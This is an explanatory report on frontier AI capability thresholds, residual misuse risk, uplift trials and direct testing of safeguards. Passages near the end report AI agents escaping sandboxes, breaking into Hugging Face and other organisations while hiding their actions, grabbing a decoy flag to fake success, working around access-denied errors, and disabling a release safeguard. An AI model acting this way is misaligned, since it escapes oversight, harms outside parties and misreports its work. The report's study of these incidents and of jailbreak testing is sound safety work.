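# Measuring how far AI capability exceeds a risk threshold after safeguards are in place

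## What a capability threshold triggers, and what it leaves unmeasured

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, publish such thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Under these frameworks, a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and, if the model has it, must add protections before going further. The frameworks began as voluntary company policies, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, they later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

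### Tests, thresholds and tiers

To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives an example. Evaluators give biology novices a series of technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen. Some novices work with the model and others with only ordinary online resources. The difference in success between the groups estimates the uplift, which is the increase in a person's or team's chance of success from using the model.

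Such trials are expensive, so developers usually start by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they have already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as guiding a novice through a laboratory protocol. Evaluators often run these tests on versions of the model that seldom refuse, so the results describe the model with its safeguards largely off. They use these versions because refusals would hide abilities that an attacker could bring out with a jailbreak (a prompting technique that gets around a model's restrictions) or some further training.

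Tests that are easy to run also saturate, which means that the best models score so close to full marks that evaluators can no longer use the test to tell them apart. Suppose one model answers 97 of 100 virology questions correctly and its successor answers 99. Evaluators can learn very little from the two extra points about how much more useful the successor would be in a laboratory.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on training compute or risk. Training compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with less of it. Aviation regulators set limits directly on risk, such as the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but nobody has the historical data or the well-understood failure modes needed to set such a limit for AI. Capability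 thresholds are a compromise, since capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is. The Forum left open how developers should determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a typical threshold, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A tier is the band of capability between two thresholds and the requirements that apply in it. Anthropic called its sets of requirements AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 applied from this CBRN threshold up to a higher one concerning help to state weapons programmes. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capable model. One example is a classifier, which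 here means a second model that reads prompts and answers and blocks those that would help someone build a biological weapon.

Developers may also have to argue that the safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to make such arguments, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described equally rigorous cases for AI as a goal the company was still working towards. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 deployment safeguards gives an idea of the form. It identified the kind of jailbreak Anthropic was most worried about, one that draws out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous domain, and set out how the company meant to meet its own standard.

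### Three ways to cross

A developer may treat a threshold as crossed because tests show the capability. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in the company's framework. Two weeks later, after several evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

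A threshold can also count as crossed because nobody can show that the model is below it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, keeping a model on baseline protections required a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold with enough confidence to act on. The company had to map the likely threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. Evaluators also had to try to elicit those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, and to forecast what further training or better prompting might add before the next round of tests. The model had to be "sufficiently" below the threshold, with some headroom for later improvements. If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had surpassed the threshold. The company expected that it might do this for a substantial period with models that had not been shown to be close to the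 threshold.

A developer may also act as a precaution, before the tests are conclusive. Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. A model can therefore be placed under the higher standard without having failed any test.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, which it applied both as a precaution and because it could not rule out that the model needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the decision began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had judged that model to be far enough below the CBRN threshold for ASL-2, but had also seen some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons (tasks that stand in for the dangerous work). It decided to put its next, most advanced model under the stronger protections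 even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice in refining them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the CBRN proxies. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers, who test a model by attacking it. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic evaluated in the same round, improved more modestly and stayed at ASL-2.

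Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the new protections. It would continue evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In the longer report, Anthropic explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. It did say it had determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

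Suppose capability lay on a single scale, with the ASL-3 threshold at *T*, the ASL-4 threshold at *U* and Opus 4 at *c*. The ASL-4 finding means that *c* is below *U* by some margin. The missing ASL-3 finding means only that Anthropic could not show *c* to be below *T* by a sufficient margin, so the distance above the threshold, *c* − *T*, could be positive, zero or negative. Evaluators can still report how much better a later model does than Opus 4 on the same tasks, but they cannot convert that gain into a distance from the threshold, because nobody has established where Opus 4 stood. A demonstrated crossing, such as Astra's, shows that the distance is positive but not how large it is.

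Another difficulty is that *T* is a phrase, not a number, so people can disagree about how much help is "significant". In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cited researchers who found the thresholds too loosely worded to act as reliable triggers and who objected that the highest tiers had no upper bound. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations it would use to decide whether a model had passed a threshold. Its recommendations to the industry now ask for a strong argument for safety at each threshold instead of a numbered safety level.

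### Which attackers, and how much help

A threshold test returns a yes or a no, or in Anthropic's version, "sufficiently far below" or "not shown". That result is enough to trigger safeguards, but to design them, developers also have to choose which actors to guard against and which kinds of help to deny them.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these actors' ability to do harm. The list of attackers therefore depends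 on a judgement about capability above the ASL-3 threshold. If a later model could meaningfully help a state programme, the reason for excluding that programme would no longer hold, but the ASL-3 threshold would not show the change because a model crosses it only once.

The deployment safeguards were just as selective. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that most of the danger lay in help with long processes that require repeated exchanges. It therefore aimed to block extended workflows, not commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat the protections, and gave less weight to jailbreaks that badly degrade the model's abilities, since a degraded model was unlikely to help an attacker much. At launch the classifiers covered biological weapons only. Anthropic also listed assumptions it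 would keep under review, including how long an attacker needs access to the model to gain uplift and how many potential attackers there are. Determining that a model has reached the capability threshold does not measure these quantities.

How much this matters depends partly on the framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards at the threshold, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Knowing that a model has crossed the threshold is enough to determine which safeguards a prescriptive framework requires. For a second assessment, the developer has to estimate how much help the model still provides despite the safeguards, and to whom.

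### Misuse and unauthorised action

The ASL-3 protections dealt with users who want a weapon and thieves who want the model's weights. A model can also cause harm by taking actions nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models circumvented the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

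Misuse and unauthorised action call for partly different safeguards. Refusals, classifiers and customer checks help keep malicious users from getting the model's help, but they do little when no malicious user is involved. For those cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies on sandboxes (isolated computing environments), training without live internet access, monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and evidence that the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment, so the test gets harder as the models improve.

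The relevant capabilities differ too. A model might be good at coaching a novice through a laboratory protocol but poor at escaping from a sandbox, so crossing one threshold gives little information about whether it has crossed the other. Anthropic's 2026 policy set a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems. It depends on whether the systems have a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, how heavily people rely on them, and what sensitive assets they can access. A change in how a model is used could therefore move it past this threshold even if its abilities stay the same.

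### The question of measurement above the line

Capability thresholds may soon matter more than they do now. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such a rule determines when a developer must demonstrate its safeguards, but not how much it must know about the model's capability beyond the limit. It therefore leaves open whether evaluators must keep measuring capability once a model has crossed a threshold, or once its developer treats it as having done so.

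Measuring capability above the threshold could have three uses. First, a developer might need it to judge whether safeguards that sufficed for the first model over the threshold still suffice for a more capable successor in the same tier. The useful quantity would be how much help a given attacker could still get from the model. Second, developers and lawmakers might need it to decide where the next tier should begin and what to require there, which would take a scale that runs well past the present threshold. Third, it might support safety arguments based on oversight and containment, in which the developer grants that a model could cause severe harm if nothing stopped it, but argues that the monitors and barriers around it would stop it. Such an argument would need evidence of how the model performs against those particular monitors and barriers.

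## Why adequate safeguards can become inadequate as capability rises

A safeguard can work as well on a more capable model as it did on the previous one and still leave more risk, because no safeguard stops every attacker and those who get through receive more help. To know whether its safeguards are still adequate, a developer therefore has to consider residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

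### A formula for residual risk

Take one group of actors, such as people with a basic science education who want to build a biological weapon. The harm that a model adds in a year through this group is roughly a product of four quantities:

*added harm = serious attempts × chance the safeguards fail × uplift in the chance of success × harm per success*

Uplift here is a difference, not a multiple, and assumes that the attacker gets the model's full help. The residual risk is the sum of the products for all groups, and the safeguards are adequate as long as that sum stays at or below an accepted level.

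To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people make 100 serious attempts a year, the safeguards fail in 10% of them, and the model's help raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The model then adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. Now suppose its successor raises the chance by 1 percentage point and the safeguards still fail 10% of the time. The successor adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If the accepted level is 0.05 a year, the same safeguards are adequate for the first model but inadequate for its successor, even though the two models may both be above the same capability threshold. To get back to 0.02, the developer has to cut the failure rate from 10% to 2%.

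The failure rate in this example is an average that can describe quite different situations. One attacker in ten might find a private way past the safeguards, or a universal jailbreak might circulate for about five weeks of the year and let everybody through during that time. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the expected number of attacks is the same, but in the second situation the developer can reduce it by noticing and fixing the jailbreak sooner.

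*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls the accepted level a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The American limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, for example, is one in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might cap the increase in criminals' chance of causing a given amount of damage at a set number of percentage points.

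A capability threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommended that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. This procedure identifies when safeguards become necessary. Developers need a separate calculation, using the same risk threshold, to determine how strong the safeguards must be for a model well past that point. Koessler and colleagues still recommended capability thresholds for most decisions because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

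### How capability changes the terms

In the worked example, capability affected risk only through uplift. A more capable model can also increase the number of attackers by helping people whom weaker models could not. Successful biological attacks are very rare, partly because, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could give the missing skill to many otherwise average people.

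More capable models can also help better-resourced attackers. The next biological threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers models that could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could manage without recruiting one. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry use measures similar to those it recommends against novices, but strong enough that even well-staffed teams would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

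In the formula, such teams form a new group with its own product. To continue the invented example, suppose they make ten attempts a year and, being more skilled, defeat the safeguards 30% of the time. Suppose also that the current model does not improve their chance of success, but its successor raises it by 2 percentage points. Even if the successor helps novices no more than the current model does, these teams would add 0.06 attacks a year, three times the original figure for novices. Each successful attack would probably also do more harm, because this threshold covers weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

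A model may also weaken the safeguards themselves, including those that other organisations run. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 could design DNA fragments that would get past this screening and still assemble into a pathogen. The models managed one or the other but never both, according to their system card (2025), the testing report released with them. *Section 2*, an online summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model could not reliably do both either. A model that could do both reliably would remove a barrier that the developer's risk estimate depends on, even if the developer's classifiers worked as well as before.

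Rising capability undermines safeguards against unauthorised action more directly, because those safeguards have to contain the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models used their own hacking ability to get out of their isolated test environment. More capable models may also become harder to monitor, which would make safeguards fail even more often.

More capable models can also help defenders. The United Kingdom is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will use frontier models to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. If this works, each successful attack will do less harm. In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, which makes attacks less likely to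 succeed.

Developers can also respond to a rise in capability by strengthening their safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two forms because of its capabilities. Claude Fable 5, the form for general use, had additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If uplift triples and the safeguards' failure rate falls to a third of its previous level, residual risk stays the same. So a rise in capability makes safeguards inadequate only if the number of capable attackers, their uplift and the harm they can do grow faster than the defences improve.

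### From hours of jailbreaking to expected harm

The formula treats each safeguard as either holding or failing. In practice, attackers can often get past a safeguard with enough effort, so the risk depends on how much effort they need. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) based a risk estimate on this effort in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagined a developer whose tests show that its assistant would meaningfully help attackers if it had no safeguards. The developer can no longer make an inability argument, which claims that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, so it has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below a threshold.

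The developer first gives a red team a set of harmful requests that represent the path to a weapon. The team tries to get useful answers from the protected assistant and records how long this takes. When a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time an attacker would need to get a new account. Experts then estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage per success (*D*), and the chance *p*(*t*) that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, as a distribution *w*(*t*). The annual risk is

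*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt*

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its safeguards, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

The calculation treats safeguards as time the attacker loses. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an attacker could make five requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and that evading the safeguards adds a fifth of a day to each request. In 60 days, the attacker makes 150 requests, spending 30 days on useful work and 30 on jailbreaking. The attacker's chance of success after 60 days is therefore the same as it would be after 30 days with the unprotected assistant. A more capable model raises that chance, even if the red team finds that jailbreaking takes as long as before, because the attacker gets more done in those 30 days of useful work.

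Clymer and colleagues also relied on capability limits that a stronger model might exceed. They assumed that an attacker needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm and that the developer can fix a failing safeguard within a month. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to reach the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a fix within a month was soon enough. They acknowledged that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm in a few days. A model that shortened the work from months to days would therefore undermine the argument, however well the safeguards had performed in red-teaming.

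Two other premises also concern capability. The developer has to argue that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices, whom Clymer and colleagues defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It also has to argue that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own. Both claims may be true of the first model over a capability threshold and false of a later one. To reuse the argument, the developer would have to test how far the later model's abilities go, even though it already knows the model is over the threshold.

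### When another bottleneck caps the harm

These arguments assume that more capability leads to more successful attacks, which may not be true if attackers also need something that the model does not provide. Olvera argued in *Tacit Knowledge* that researchers long ago published protocols for most of the techniques relevant to building a biological weapon, so the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times, and even moving small amounts of liquid with a pipette can take a student more than fifty attempts to get right.

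Suppose that an attacker needs correct instructions, materials and laboratory skill, and that the model helps only with the instructions. Suppose also that the attacker has a 5% chance of getting the materials and a 4% chance of having enough skill, both invented figures. With perfect instructions, the attacker succeeds 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of the time, so no model can provide more than 0.2 percentage points of uplift. The first example had that same uplift and safeguards that failed 10% of the time, and the model added 0.02 attacks a year. Under the assumptions here, no model could add more than that.

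If 0.02 is an acceptable level, the developer has no reason to find out whether a new model gives good instructions or superb ones. Evaluators could add a harder set of tasks to their graded series, but the result would not change their judgement of the safeguards. A graph of harm against capability would be flat in this region.

The ceiling holds only if the model does not help people overcome the bottlenecks themselves. If a model could coach people well enough to double the chance that they have the necessary skill, the ceiling would double too. There is some evidence of such coaching. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. A developer that relies on a bottleneck therefore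 needs evidence about laboratory skill or access to materials, which a harder knowledge test would not provide. The argument is also weaker outside biology, because a hacker needs no laboratory and some cyberattacks might take only a few requests to a model.

### Evidence from uplift trials

Uplift trials can help show whether the curve is steep or flat. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how one builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many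 completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group, so the models gave no measurable uplift on the main endpoint. But so few people finished that Hong and colleagues put the trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at only about 36%. After seeing the results, they pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

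At least with the models of mid-2025, uplift appeared much larger in trials that people completed at a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In AISI's research, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), noted that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

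It matters a great deal why the laboratory participants failed. If they lacked practised hands, better models might help them little. If the models gave them bad advice, better models could help them considerably more. Some of the evidence favours the second explanation:

- During the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents.
- Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.
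- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire.
- Growing cells, which supposedly depends on tacit skill, turned out to be easier than expected, and 55% of the group without AI managed it.

On the other hand, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that demonstrations taught them something that text did not. The trial also left out acquiring materials, so it provides no evidence about that bottleneck. The results do not justify assuming that the curve will always stay flat.

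Measuring the slope requires testing at least two models, preferably with the same test. Anthropic has come closest to doing this. For the Claude 4 system card, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections.

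In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a harder trial, in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Anthropic treated an uplift of more than 2 times as an important signal, although it called this bar highly conservative. The scorers also counted critical failures, errors that would probably make a protocol unworkable.

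| Model | Uplift, weapon acquisition plan | Uplift, virus protocol | Critical failures in virus protocol (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53× | 1.32× | 9.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70× | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53× | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not reported | 1.97× | 5.8 |

Measured uplift on the virus protocol rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. The AI group's score as a multiple of the control group's rose by 8%, while the gap between the two scores rose by nearly half, from about 22 points to 33 on a 100-point scale. The two measures differ because both groups had four days in the later trial instead of two, so the control group also did better. The residual-risk formula uses the gap, but a gap in scores for a written protocol doesn't measure the difference in the chance of a successful attack.

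A multiple is also of little use for judging risk without the baseline. If an attacker's chance of success without AI is 0.1%, an uplift of 2.8 times adds 0.18 percentage points. If that chance is 5%, the same uplift adds 9 points. Small samples also make the multiple itself uncertain. Anthropic reported the acquisition scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those ranges express the uncertainty in each average, the true multiple for Opus 4 could be from about 1.3 to 6.3, which includes both of Anthropic's limits.

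All of these results concern models from 2025. No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the work of Hong and colleagues with models from 2026, but written protocols provide newer evidence. According to *Section 2*, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 as a sign of meaningfully greater capability, so Mythos Preview would pass that mark if the scoring stayed the same. Still, nobody produced a complete protocol. People using Opus 4.6 also did slightly worse than those using its predecessor, which suggests a fair amount of noise.

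The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed seven companies, of which only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial for biological weapons.

### What if the inputs are off by a factor of ten?

Nobody knows the inputs to this formula. There have been too few biological attacks to estimate the number of serious attempts with any confidence, and the harm from a successful one could range from a handful of deaths to a pandemic. Suppose each of the formula's four terms is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If the estimate is 0.02 attacks a year, the true figure could easily be 0.0002 or 2, so comparing the estimate with an accepted level of 0.05 would be nearly meaningless.

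Expert judgement does not clearly solve the problem. Before the laboratory trial, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. These predictions were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. Clymer and colleagues called their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggested cautious assumptions as one remedy but warned that too much caution would lead to false alarms. If four terms that are multiplied together were each set ten times too high, the estimate would be 10,000 times too high.

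The objection is much weaker when a developer compares two models. If the same people would attack with either model and do the same harm, the number of attempts and the harm per success cancel out, so the ratio of the new risk to the old one depends only on how uplift and the failure rate have changed. If uplift doubles, the developer needs to halve the failure rate to keep the risk the same, even if it doesn't know how many attackers there are. If the new model provides no more uplift than an old one whose safeguards were adequate, the same safeguards will still be adequate.

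Anthropic reasoned in much this way in July 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it judged that the model posed no more chemical and biological risk than the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and therefore applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. This step required comparing models that were all over the same threshold, but not an absolute estimate of risk.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one also has limits. If the developer was wrong to consider the first model's safeguards adequate, every later judgement based on that one contains the same mistake. And if the new model helps a group of attackers that the old one could not, there is no earlier uplift to compare with, so the developer has to estimate that group's risk from scratch.

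Small increases can also add up. After ten successive 20% increases in uplift, a model provides about six times as much uplift as the original. Anthropic warned of a similar "frog-boiling effect" in one of its biology tests, where gradual changes could hide the crossing of an important threshold. A developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one for which it made a full case that the safeguards were adequate, not just with its immediate predecessor.

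## Testing the safeguards directly instead of measuring the capability

Even comparing two models requires estimating how much each would help an attacker, and such estimates are slow to produce and uncertain. Once a model has crossed a threshold, a developer who wants to avoid them can have skilled people attack the model's safeguards and see whether they hold. If the safeguards hold, attackers get little help however capable the model is, and the developer doesn't have to work out how far it exceeds the threshold.

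### The case for stopping at the threshold

An outside attacker normally faces the protected model, so testing that model comes closest to what will happen in practice. In the residual-risk formula, uplift matters only when the safeguards fail. Suppose people make 100 serious attempts a year and the safeguards fail once in 100,000 attempts (both numbers are invented). Even a model that raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points would add only one successful attack in 10,000 years. With safeguards that good, a large error in estimating uplift would hardly matter.

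Capability is also a poor guide to how well safeguards work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variance in robustness (R² = 0.097). According to AISI, robustness depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into its defences. A more capable system could even be easier to attack if its monitor had not improved too. A developer that tested its model on harder tasks would therefore learn little about whether its classifiers can withstand attacks.

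Measuring dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, because evaluators often switch off safeguards to do it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such an evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. When AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Tests that leave the safeguards on carry less of this risk.

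OpenAI acted partly on this reasoning in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls while the capability assessment was still under way.

### Refusal rates and expert hours

The simplest direct test measures the model's refusal rate. Testers send the model harmful requests, worded to get past its training, and count how many it refuses. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold drop.

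These rates describe the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company left out the classifiers and other protections that customers' requests pass through, so the full product should be harder to jailbreak. The comparison is also somewhat biased against Sol, because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. To limit bias in Astra's favor, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not contributed to Astra's training data.

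A refusal rate per request can overstate how safe a model is, since attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, a model that refused 91.5% of them would refuse all ten in a series only 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). For a model that refused 59%, the figure would be 0.5%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each answer. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that adapt during a conversation, and the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in a set number of attempts.

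Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, took a similar approach to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Given 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. (The match with the other 8.5% is a coincidence.)

AISI instead measures the effort of defeating safeguards by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one leading system, and more than 7 hours to get it from another released six months later. They defeated the earlier system through a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the later one. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

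Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's testers needed about 5 hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Expert hours are easier to use in a risk estimate than refusal rates, because Clymer and colleagues treated safeguards as time that an attacker loses. But AISI's results also weaken the case for relying on safeguards alone. By late 2025, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The failure rate of one in 100,000 in the example above would be far too optimistic for attackers that skilled. The safeguards of that period delayed them somewhat, by several hours in the better systems.

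### Decoy tests

Evaluators plant decoys, also called honeypots, to find out what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A honeypot is a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone.

OpenAI built its decoy test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which models have to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI placed a second flag in the test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. Getting this flag took about as much work as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, so a model that kept failing at its assigned task had an easier way to appear successful.

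Sol tried to take the decoy in 56% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without their cyber safeguards, so this tested their alignment, which is one layer of the protection against unauthorised action.

If a model makes no attempts in *n* independent runs, its true attempt rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 runs with no attempts, that upper limit would be 1%, a rate at which a thousand agents would make about ten attempts. OpenAI also warned that the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

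In other OpenAI tests, Astra seems better behaved than Sol, but it still misbehaves sometimes. When a workplace task ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them in a simulated workspace. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included changing a safeguard on software releases so that it could finish a job.

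### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox while working on ExploitGym problems. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, communicating with each other and trying to conceal what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were down as part of the testing. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

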